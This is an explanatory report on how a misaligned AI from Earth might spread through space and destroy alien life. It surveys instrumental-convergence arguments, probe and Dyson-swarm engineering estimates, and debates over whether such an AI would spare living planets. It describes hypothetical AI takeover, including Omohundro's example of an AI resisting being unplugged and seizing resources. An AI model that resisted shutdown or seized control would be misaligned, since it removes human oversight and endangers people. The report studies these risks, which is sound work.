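# The harm a misaligned AI from Earth could do to alien life

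## The claim and where it came from

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. A chatbot that flatters its users might qualify, but this report concerns an AI capable enough to overcome human opposition to its goals. Most writing on that danger covers only the harm on Earth, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A much smaller literature considers the harm beyond Earth. If the AI spread to other stars and used the resources there for its own ends, it might destroy alien civilizations and planets that have life. It might also occupy space that other civilizations would later have settled.

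Nobody has confirmed any life beyond Earth, so the claim is entirely conditional.

1. A misaligned AI takes control of Earth.
2. It spreads beyond the solar system.
3. It reaches worlds that hold life.
4. It converts those worlds to its own uses, or destroys them in passing.
5. The loss matters morally.
6. The loss would not have happened anyway.

People tend to forget that the same harm might have happened without misalignment. Another expanding civilization might have destroyed the same world a little later. Or humanity, with its AI under control, might have spread to the same stars and treated the worlds there just as badly. In either case the loss is real, but misalignment did not add to it.

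The harm is the product of these links. Let T be the probability of the takeover and S the probability that the AI then spreads. Let N be the number of living worlds it would reach, D the fraction of them it would ruin, V the moral weight of an average one, and C the share of the loss that would not have happened anyway. The expected harm is then

E = T × S × N × D × V × C

With the made-up values T = 10%, S = 50%, N = 1,000, D = 90% and C = 50%, the expected loss from misalignment is 22.5 living worlds, each of which must still be weighted by V. If any factor is zero, so is the result. V could be negative for someone who thinks that most alien lives contain more suffering than good.

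Several of these quantities depend on how common alien life is, which is unknown, so they have to be multiplied within each scenario before the results are averaged. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, the AI would reach no living worlds. In the other, it would reach 1,000, but so many other civilizations are expanding that the AI causes only a tenth of the loss. The expected loss caused by the AI is the average of 0 and 100, which is 50 worlds. Averaging N and C separately gives 500 worlds and 0.55 (if C is set at 1 in the empty scenario), and multiplying those averages gives the wrong answer of 275.

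### Why an AI would leave Earth

The second condition requires the AI to have a motive for acquiring other stars. Hardly anyone would deliberately give it that goal, but the usual argument relies instead on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. By "drives" he meant tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI would have unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2007) had already written that the drive to acquire resources "promotes rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

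Omohundro's standard example is a robot that gets utility only from winning chess games. An unplugged robot can't win games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Nothing in its goal counts against murder. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies the same reasoning to space, where most resources are. An agent that reaches those resources early can use them for longer and keep others from using them, so it has a reason to reach every region first. If someone else already holds the resources, the methods he lists for getting them include trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. He does not mention aliens, but his argument does not exempt them.

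The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the case into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

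The thesis extends to other stars because an AI could reach them using few of its own resources. Bostrom's AI would use von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair themselves and build copies of themselves from local material. After the first successful launch, the copies would continue the expansion, so the AI would only have to supply the resources for about one probe. Even a modest use for extra matter would then be reason enough to go. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still harvest distant stars to build computers for planning and defences around the planet. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources on checking the count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Bostrom expects a sphere of infrastructure to grow around the planet of origin at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the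 universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

He hedges this in two places. He says that probes could colonize much of the observable universe "assuming it is uninhabited by intelligent life", and he grants that an AI that cannot rule out powerful rivals faces strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands. The argument is therefore weakest when the aliens are powerful. Neither hedge gives much reason to think that a planet of microbes or an early Bronze Age society would be safe.

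Bostrom also lists reasons why an AI without rivals might not pursue a technology. It might discount the future very steeply, have a final value that forbids the technology, or judge that the technology could threaten its internal stability. The risk to stability seems serious for an AI about to send self-copying machines too far away to supervise quickly.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more basic objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposes that an AI's desires are picked at random and uses decision theory to work out which choices they would favour. He finds some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's current desires. But he concludes that we should not think such an AI more likely than not to acquire resources. Critics reply that convergence was always about actions that leave an agent better placed for later, and that his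 models contain no such actions. It is also unclear how far a result about random desires applies to an AI whose desires come from training. Still, the objection shifts some of the burden of proof to those who expect a capable AI to expand. They have to argue for expansion from the AI's goals and from how few resources the probes would take, rather than assume it.

### Who would be harmed

The possible victims fall into three groups, and the chain runs differently for each.

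Life without civilization is the broadest category. It ranges from a film of microbes under the ice of a moon to a planet full of forests and animals, none of which could resist or bargain. It is also the category where it is least clear whether the loss would matter much, at least for the microbes.

Civilizations confined to their home system are in roughly humanity's present position. They have language, history and perhaps telescopes. If the AI took their planet or star, they would have nowhere else to go and would die much as humans would have died before them. A planet or moon in either group is a living world.

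A spacefaring civilization, biological or artificial, settles other star systems and keeps spreading. One that already exists might fight the AI or make a deal with it. It would probably lose territory, because the AI would hold stars that the civilization would otherwise have settled. This harm is called displacement. Civilizations that do not exist yet can also be displaced, if they arise after the AI has occupied the star systems around them. The formula above still works for them if N counts the star systems they would have settled rather than the worlds that already have life.

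Life can move from one of these groups to another over time. If left alone for two billion years, a planet of microbes might produce a spacefaring civilization. An AI that dismantled the planet now would therefore take something from all three groups, although only the microbes would exist at the time.

### From runaway probes to runaway AI

The worry is older than research on AI alignment, and it began as a side issue in a debate over whether aliens exist. The Fermi observation is that we see no sign of them on Earth or in the sky. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that we see none because there are none. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the case with self-replicating probes. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) recounts his argument that a probe would go to a neighbouring star, build copies of itself from the raw materials there and send them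 on, until they had filled the Galaxy. A single civilization that launched one probe would be enough. Tipler concluded that aliens do not exist, because there are no probes here.

Some of his critics answered that no sane civilization would build such machines, in letters that *Physics Today* printed in 1982 and *Science Frontiers* summarized. One objection was that the machines would consume huge amounts of energy and materials and might turn on humanity as a competitor they did not need. Another was that radiation in space could alter their programs and so change their objectives. Nobody called this misalignment at the time, but the term fits a probe whose goals have drifted from its makers' intentions.

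Carl Sagan and William Newman made the fullest reply in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they held that self-reproducing probes would endanger their creators and any species they met on the way. They assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler had. At that rate, the probes would by now have begun to consume a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials, and we would have noticed. Sagan and Newman inferred that other civilizations exist and have realized that building such probes would be suicidal. Their argument faces an objection Hart had already raised, that any explanation based on what civilizations choose must hold for all of them at all times.

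Engineers have since proposed building the restraint into the machine. In *The Prospect of von Neumann Probes* (2022), Ellery describes a counter that would cap the number of times a probe can copy itself, modeled on the limit on how many times animal cells can divide. This might reassure a careful builder, but a misaligned AI that designed its own probes would have no obvious reason to include such a counter.

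The astronomer and novelist David Brin gave the danger a place among the standard explanations for why we see no sign of alien civilizations. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) surveys those explanations and includes "deadly probes", an idea that owes a good deal to Fred Saberhagen's novels about the Berserkers, machines that hunt down life. In *Xenology*, Brin adds that life might be rare because some civilization released such machines by accident. This is very close to the modern claim, except that the machines always come from a civilization other than ours.

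The physicist S. Jay Olson connected the probes to the theory of AI, but he too was writing about alien civilizations rather than ours. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2017) is mainly about the boundary that forms where two expanding civilizations meet. In the introduction, he points out that the basic drives make the temperament of aliens less important than one might suppose. Even a species made up entirely of monks who have given up worldly gain could, by carelessly building a superintelligence, cause one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe. Olson presents this as an implication of the AI literature, which he does not test. He was thinking of what astronomers on Earth might one day see, but the same reasoning applies to an accident on Earth.

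Turchin (2018) proposes the term "a-risk" for an event in which humans cause the extinction of aliens or prevent them from ever appearing. The term comes from "We are the risk for aliens", a short section of *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, which mostly classifies the ways aliens could harm humans. The two main routes he names are a wave of expansion by an AI from Earth and a physics experiment that accidentally destabilizes the vacuum of space. He judges such a catastrophe worse than human extinction because it would kill many more sentient beings. He also counts it as a harm if colonists use up planets where life could have arisen. He cites a 2018 argument by the physicist Alexander Berezin that the first civilization to expand will be the last, because it stops all the others from appearing.

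Turchin gives no estimate of how likely any of this is or how many aliens there are to harm. His passing remark that the AI wave is a danger to others "whether friendly or not" may matter more. If he is right, the sixth condition may not hold, because an AI that faithfully served human wishes might do as much damage to aliens as one that had killed us all. The harm to aliens would then add nothing to the case for preventing misalignment. Turchin gives no argument, however, that a human-led expansion would be that careless of other life.

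Nate Soares takes the opposite view, and his 2023 parable is probably the most vivid statement of the claim. It now appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the parable, some AI engineers discuss whether their system's values will be simple or complex. One of them finds simple values implausible and is pleased, because he likes complexity. Then the system becomes superintelligent. It burns the humans and the biosphere for fuel, strips the hydrogen from the Sun and sets off at close to the speed of light to pull other stars apart. Some of those stars have "fledgling alien civilizations" orbiting them, and the aliens and their children burn too. The AI uses the matter to build galaxies of intricate puppet shows, all different,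 with nobody to watch them.

Soares wrote the parable to challenge the engineer's comfort in complexity. He gives the aliens only two sentences, to show that the waste extends beyond humanity. In the text around the parable, Soares and Yudkowsky make the more general claim that most possible minds do not value a diversity of minds. An AI of that sort would probably use so many resources that no other civilization could exist, or later arise, in its region of the universe. They contrast this with a future in which humanity's descendants live alongside alien civilizations. Their answer to Turchin's worry is therefore a hope about what humans would do, and the sixth condition depends on that hope being right. The parable is not evidence for the other five conditions either, because Soares assumes that the AI escapes, that it can travel at nearly the speed of light, and that there are fledgling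 civilizations within its reach.

### The better-known question

Far more people have asked whether an alien AI threatens us than whether ours threatens aliens. Turchin describes several ways an alien AI could harm us: a wave of probes already on its way here, a radio message carrying a hostile program, or dormant machines in the solar system that would activate when humanity crosses some threshold. The probes would cause harm by the same mechanism as in the claim about Earth's AI, with the roles exchanged, and the two questions are easy to confuse.

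There is different evidence for the risk of an alien AI reaching Earth and the risk of an AI from Earth reaching aliens. Earth has existed for more than four billion years without being consumed by an alien AI, which suggests that such arrivals are rare, though people could hardly have observed anything else. Turchin spreads the chance of an alien arrival over Earth's history and gets about one in 40 million for this century. This calculation doesn't apply to an AI from Earth, which would set out soon after people had built it and lost control of it. Earth's history provides very little evidence about when that might happen.

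The remedies differ as well. Humanity could perhaps protect itself from an alien AI by staying silent, not running programs received from space, or preparing a defence. The danger to aliens from an AI made on Earth begins with decisions people on Earth are making, and the aliens, if they exist, have no say in them.

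## How far and how fast such an AI could spread

The number of living worlds an AI from Earth could harm depends first on how many places it could reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed plan for reaching them. They wanted to know how puzzling it is that no aliens have arrived here, so they looked for a method any technological civilization could use to travel between galaxies, with humanity as their worked example.

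The plan needs technology that doesn't exist yet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to imitate anything nature does and automate any task. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so the first assumption implies that people will be able to build self-replicating machines and AI. The second implies that machines could do a job of any size, given enough energy and time. Both assumptions are more plausible for an AI that has already overpowered humanity, though nobody knows how long even that AI would need to build a working replicator.

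### Energy from Mercury

The plan begins by dismantling Mercury and turning half of its material into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the system turns a third of the sunlight it catches into usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into launching material off the planet, and that each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit. The new collectors beam their energy back to Mercury, so each batch is far larger than the one before. Under these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes just over 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

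The exact inputs don't matter much because the growth is exponential. Even if each batch took ten years, the job would take no more than a century.

The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which accelerate probes with magnets, so the probes don't have to carry fuel for departure.

### The probe

The replicator, which does the copying and building, is the part that has to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI. They point out that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. No engineer has built anything close to this. Their upper limit is a 500-ton design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

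Braking is the expensive part, because the probe has to carry that fuel with it. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass required:

m₀ / m₁ = exp( artanh(v/c) / u )

Here m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass left afterwards, v is the speed to be lost, c is the speed of light and u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 0.084 for a fusion rocket. For braking from 80% of the speed of light, the ratio of m₀ to m₁ is then about 450,000, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of nearly 14 tons, which they round up to 15. A fission rocket, which has a slower exhaust, would be adequate for braking from 50% of light speed, but from 80% the same replicator would need a probe of 32 million tons.

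The other hazard is dust, because at these speeds a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of grains large enough to destroy it, one probe should arrive for every exp(dAρ) launched. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the probe folds down to one square centimetre for the crossing, and get the following totals for a launch at every galaxy within range.

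| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Farthest reach (light years) | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tons | 2 | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tons | 2 | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

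The last column assumes that the whole swarm powers the launch, and the six hours in the paper's title come from the 80% case. These times depend heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. With the 500-ton replicator, the launch would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. Even that might not stop an AI willing to wait. Armstrong and Sandberg also note that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

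The paper names rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest points of the design. It warns that ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. By the paper's own formula, this would mainly affect the fastest probes, because ten times the dust raises the number of probes needed per galaxy to its tenth power. For the most distant targets, probes traveling at 99% of light speed would have to number about 700 trillion instead of 31. At 80%, the number would rise from fewer than two to about a thousand, and the swarm could power them in roughly four months.

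### Copying and relaunching

On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, multiplies, dismantles whatever it needs and builds a swarm around the local star. It then sends probes to the other stars of that galaxy almost simultaneously. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes such a search as limited only by resources, regardless of whether a place is fit to settle. A system with no habitable worlds would therefore work as a base.

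Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their final galaxy, so two or three generations would cover every star within reach. In older models, probes move in short hops. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) has probes travel at 1% of light speed in hops of up to 100 light years, with 1,000 years for copying at each stop. A 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years, so the stops slow the frontier only slightly, to ten elevenths of the probes' speed. The same stops would slow faster probes much more. At 80% of light speed, the hop takes 125 years but copying still takes 1,000, so the frontier moves at about 9% of light speed.

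Stops barely slow an expansion between galaxies. Olson modelled an expansion through 44,215 galaxies with jumps of at most 60 million light years. Coasting takes so long that launch, braking and copying together take up a tiny fraction of the journey, so the frontier advances at a nearly constant speed.

The number of generations also affects whether the expansion would break down by itself. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) proposes that copying errors would build up over generations, as they can in the machinery that makes proteins in cells, until the probes could no longer reproduce. In its toy model, the stars are five light years apart and the frontier slows as it approaches a maximum radius. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to make such a model realistic. Errors would have fewer chances to build up over three long flights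 than over thousands of short hops, although a 30-gram machine would still have to multiply many times at each stop. An AI could also check each copy against a stored master.

### The limit set by expanding space

An AI with unlimited time still couldn't reach everything, because the space between distant galaxies is growing and the growth is speeding up. Cosmologists measure this expansion with the scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. The comoving distance to a galaxy is its actual distance at some time divided by the scale factor at that time. A galaxy that moves away from us only because space is expanding therefore keeps the same comoving distance, which equals its actual distance today.

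A probe that keeps re-accelerating to speed v after its launch at time t₀ covers a comoving distance of

d(t) = v × ∫ dt′ / a(t′), taken from t₀ to t

The scale factor a is 1 today, so a probe at 80% of light speed gains 0.8 light years of comoving distance in a year. Once cosmic distances have doubled, it will gain only 0.4 light years in a year. In the standard model of cosmology, these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. The yearly gains will then shrink so quickly that their sum never passes a fixed total, however long the probe flies.

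Light leaving Earth now can eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, according to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that the sphere within this distance holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. This is less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe. Nothing leaving Earth today will ever reach the others.

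A slower probe can reach a smaller sphere of the universe. At a constant 80% of light speed, the sphere's radius is 13.2 billion light years, 80% of what it would be at light speed. Its volume is 0.8³, or about half, of the light-speed volume, and it contains roughly 10 billion galaxies. At 50% of light speed, the probe can reach 2.5 billion galaxies.

These counts are much higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's for two reasons. Their probes accelerate once and then coast, so they slow down relative to the galaxies they pass as space expands, while Ord's probes stop along the way and speed up again. Ord also counts more galaxies in each volume of space, because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones. Using 10 billion galaxies instead of 762 million raises N, the number of living worlds within reach, more than tenfold for the same estimate of how common life is.

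The expansion of the universe gives the AI little reason to hurry. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, but that is only one part in five billion of the galaxies it could reach. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of them, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. An AI that doubted whether it could control its probes could work on the problem for a very long time and lose little, provided it wasn't worried that someone else would reach those galaxies first.

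If a probe travels at 80% of light speed, it can get about 7.3 billion light years away before the expansion of the universe prevents its reports from ever reaching home. Only about a sixth of the galaxies it could reach are within that distance. An AI that stayed home would never learn what its probes did in the rest.

All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, behaves as the standard model says. In the alternatives Ord considers, the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite if the acceleration were weaker. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no such limit, though the probes would eventually meet other civilizations on every side. In nearly all of these cases, the AI could reach everything within the nearest few million light years.

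### A timetable at 80% of light speed

Gravity holds the Milky Way together and binds it to Andromeda, so the expansion of space does not affect journeys within the galaxy or to Andromeda, and each travel time is the distance divided by the speed. These times are counted from launch, about three decades after work begins on Mercury.

| Destination | Distance (light years) | Light from the launch arrives | Probe arrives | Gap |
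|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearby star | 100 | 100 years | 125 years | 25 years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | about 75,000 | 75,000 years | 94,000 years | 19,000 years |
| Andromeda | about 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 3.1 million years | 600,000 years |

Light from the launch would reach the destination before the probe did, and the time between the two arrivals is the most warning that anyone there could get from seeing the launch. Faster probes would give less warning. At 99% of light speed, the inhabitants of the nearby star would have about one year.

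Flights inside the Galaxy might well be slower, since there is more dust between stars than between galaxies. With the 1,000-year stops and 100-light-year hops, probes would need about 840,000 years to reach the far side at 80% of light speed, and around eight million years at 1%. Earth has had animals for more than 500 million years, so even the slowest of these expansions would reach most living planets in the Milky Way before they changed much. But a civilization at humanity's present level could change beyond recognition in 94,000 years, though perhaps not in 125 years.

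Spreading beyond the Local Group would take a very long time. Ord finds that a steady expansion would reach half of the galaxies it could ever reach within 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe, and 99% of them within 100 billion. Most of the living worlds in those galaxies would therefore be ones that don't exist yet.

### Whether it would go at all

S, the probability that the AI spreads once it has taken over Earth, has to cover motive as well as engineering.

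Armstrong and Sandberg argue that most civilizations able to expand would try to, and several of their reasons carry over to an AI. Copies around many stars would protect it from a nearby supernova. It would also have a motive, which Omohundro describes too, to reach distant galaxies before rivals. Even if it had no use for those galaxies itself, a rival could use them against it. Armstrong and Sandberg also argue, as Hart did, that restraint prevents expansion only if it is unanimous. If the takeover left several AIs in charge, or one AI with factions, a single dissenter with a launcher could start the expansion.

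The most practical reason to doubt that the AI would spread is that it might not survive long enough. Destroying human civilization takes less ability than destroying it and continuing to run with nobody left to maintain the power stations and chip factories, so an AI could become capable of the first before the second. If it released an engineered pandemic and then shut down when the electricity grid failed, it would never spread beyond Earth. Developers may also train their systems to put little weight on their own survival or on the distant future. That training might fail along with the rest of the alignment effort, but it might also partly succeed and leave an AI that is dangerous on Earth but has no interest in expanding into space.

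Some goals need few resources. Gallow imagines an AI whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources would just delay it. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few of them try to earn it, because of what they would have to give up. A launch that takes six hours of sunlight seems to us to need little energy, but on this view, the amount of energy alone doesn't tell us how much the AI would be giving up, because that depends on its goals.

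Philosophers have recently been fairly critical of the general argument for instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the informal case and the mathematical theorems meant to support it, and concludes that neither establishes a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow that AIs may want power but doubt that they would want it enough to destroy humanity for it. They note that states also seek power without obliterating every competitor.

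These criticisms are aimed mainly at T, the probability of a takeover, whereas S applies only after a takeover has happened. An AI that only wanted to deliver milk would probably not have seized a planet, so one that did has shown that it wanted a great deal of control over something and was willing to act on that. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, supports this reading. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little in general, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an AI in sole control of the solar system would clearly be such an agent.

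An AI also becomes more likely to spread the longer it lasts, because a single decision to leave is enough. If the chance of a launch were one in a thousand each century, the chance of at least one launch within 100,000 years would be about 63%. An AI could avoid this by keeping its goals fixed, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI that was content to stay home might later decide to leave, although one that had set out to fill the universe might also abandon that goal.

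None of these arguments gives a numerical estimate. An AI that survives its own takeover and can run an industrial economy without people seems more likely than not to expand. The chance that an AI gets that far is harder to judge, and a low chance would reduce S however strong the AI's motive to expand.

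## What would happen to a living planet in its path

Suppose the AI expands and one of its probes reaches a star with a living planet. D, the share of living worlds the AI would ruin, depends on what it wants from such systems and whether it has any reason to leave their living planets alone. It could kill everything on a planet without any interest in the inhabitants, by using the light and material they depend on.

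Take an Earth twin, a planet with Earth's size and oceans, at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun.

### How resource use would end its biosphere

In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material leaves in the last four. If the probe built collectors around the star at that pace, the Earth twin would have nearly normal daylight for about 27 years and then lose most of it within four.

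Photosynthesis would stop, and almost all life on Earth's surface depends on it. Ocean algae live for days or weeks, so the animals that feed on them would starve within months. Some land animals could last for years on seeds, wood and dead matter.

Whether the planet would also freeze depends on where the AI's waste heat goes. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post about an AI wholly indifferent to humanity, Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once the AI has wrapped the Sun in collectors. But collectors turn starlight into work, and the work ends up as heat, which must escape. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would glow in the infrared at about 360 °C and give off as much power as the star, so an Earth twin farther out might stay warm even though it would be dark.

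If the swarm were outside the planet's orbit, the planet would keep its daylight and overheat. A complete shell at twice the planet's distance would settle at about 5 °C. Its inner side would shine 340 watts of infrared onto each square metre of the planet, on top of the average of 240 watts of sunlight that each square metre already absorbs. The extra heat would probably evaporate the oceans.

The planet would freeze if the AI sent the energy elsewhere, for example by beaming it to machines in the outer system. The top 100 metres of ocean would cool by nearly 20 °C in the first year. Ice would then insulate the water below, so the deep ocean would take tens of thousands of years to freeze. Microbes that live on chemicals from rock, at seafloor vents or deep in the crust, would survive the longest.

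Factories on the planet would heat it too. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists boiling the oceans among the ways an industrial expansion might kill humans by default. A planet sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so

T₂ = T₁ × (P₂ / P₁)^(1/4)

where T is the surface temperature in kelvins and P is the heat the planet has to shed. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. After about 13 doublings, that would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs, so P would be twice what it is now. The surface would be about 55 °C hotter, even before the extra water vapour trapped more heat.

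The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in the comments, thought the by-products of rapid industrialization were a more important danger to humans than the swarm. The swarm is probably the greater danger to aliens, because an AI from Earth would build its first factories on Earth, while a probe arriving elsewhere could build on bodies with less gravity and no corrosive air or water.

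### Taking the planet or the star apart

The AI might also want the planet's material. The energy needed to pull a body apart against its own gravity, if its density is even throughout, is

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. For an Earth twin this comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules, or about 2.5 × 10³² with Earth's dense core. The star emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the job takes about a week of its output.

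| Body | Energy to take it apart (joules) | Equivalent output of a Sun-like star | Energy per kilogram (megajoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon the size of Europa | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 minutes | 1.2 |
| Planet like Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 78 minutes | 5.4 |
| Earth twin | 2.2 × 10³² | 6.8 days | 38 |
| Planet like Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years | 1,100 |

If energy losses were the same as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, only a thirtieth of the starlight would go into lifting material, and dismantling the Earth twin would take about seven months.

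Removing a kilogram of rock from an Earth twin takes seven times as much energy as removing one from a planet like Mercury, so the AI would probably start with the smaller bodies. But the Earth twin could still be worth the effort. If a kilogram of its rock made one square metre of collector at the planet's distance from the star, the collector would take about a day to gather the energy used to remove that rock. Once the swarm caught all the starlight, more collectors would be useless, and the AI would need another use for the rock, such as building computers or probes. Earth holds about half of the rock in the solar system outside the Sun and the giant planets, so an AI with a use for a lot of rock would have trouble leaving an Earth twin in a similar system intact.

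The table applies differently to life under ice. Jupiter's moon Europa probably has an ocean beneath its frozen surface, kept liquid by Jupiter's tides. Such an ocean would survive the loss of its star's light, though a rough estimate of the heat flow suggests that the ice above it would about double in thickness. But such a moon is among the easiest sources of material in its system, and an AI that took it apart would kill whatever lived there. Subsurface life is therefore safer than surface life from an AI that collects energy, but probably in more danger from one that collects matter.

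The star itself is the largest source of matter. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that the physical limit on how much a computer can do rises with its mass-energy. Left alone, the Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant. Lifting a kilogram of hydrogen off the Sun's surface takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, and fusing that kilogram releases more than 3,000 times as much.

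An AI that mined the star would freeze the planet long before it finished. A lighter star is much dimmer, and its planets drift outward as its gravity weakens. If the AI removed a tenth of the star's mass, the light reaching an Earth twin would eventually fall by almost half.

Soares adds the biosphere to the list of fuels. He estimates that burning a square metre of it would release ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he is recalling an old calculation he hasn't checked for years. That energy might matter to a new AI in a hurry on Earth, but it would be trivial to an AI with a swarm, because all the living matter on Earth would yield about as much energy as the Sun emits in 50 microseconds.

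### What sparing it would cost

A planet of radius R at distance d from its star receives a fraction πR² / (4πd²) of the star's light. For a planet with Earth's size and orbit, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

The swarm would need a much larger gap than this number suggests. Because a star appears as a disc in the sky, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide to keep the whole star visible from the planet. The gap would cover 14 millionths of the swarm and would have to follow the planet around its orbit. Collectors farther out could catch the light that passed through the gap and missed the planet, which would bring the loss towards the lower number. Even an AI that wanted to put the star out and save its hydrogen could light the planet with lamps. At perfect efficiency, the lamps would burn about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second,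 or four trillionths of the star's mass over a billion years.

Leaving the planet intact also means giving up its material, which is the larger loss, at three millionths of the star's mass. That is still very small, but an AI that decided to spare living worlds would lose it in every inhabited system. If f is the fraction of systems with a living planet, and s is the share of each such system's resources lost by sparing the planet, the AI would lose f × s of its total resources.

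An AI generous enough to save Earth might still not save every living planet, if life is common enough. Giving up a trillionth of its matter for the sake of weaker beings would be far more than enough to save Earth, which is one planet among the 10²¹ or more stars within reach. But if s is three millionths, a trillionth would be enough to save every living planet only if fewer than one system in three million had one. If the AI gave up a billionth, the limit would be one system in 3,000.

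### Whether a low price is a reason to pay it

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the solar system's other resources would not be enough to make an AI leave Earth alone. He compares the sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to. Likewise, an AI that left a gap in its swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it would have reason to do so only if it wanted something on Earth to live.

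If the AI did want that, Yudkowsky adds, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need only 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Christiano accepts the logic, but he guessed in 2023 that killing humanity would gain an AI only something like a billionth or a trillionth more resources. He thinks that with so little at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival would decide the outcome. He pointed out that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, which he put at $100 a year for all of humanity, on many goals they care little about. His examples include preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and helping aliens.

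In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another post by Soares from 2023, Christiano based this on humans, the only kind of intelligent mind anyone has observed. He thought that humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, so he found it odd to be confident that an AI would devote a million times less. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

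Soares had already written at the end of *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a little, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In his reply to Christiano, he doubted that human kindness is what Christiano takes it to be. If he could satisfy the preferences of all fish for $5, he would rather spend the money on helping them grow into beings who understand friendship. He thinks most of the many ways to care about a weak creature don't leave it with a life it would have wanted. Christiano answered that ordinary people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else.

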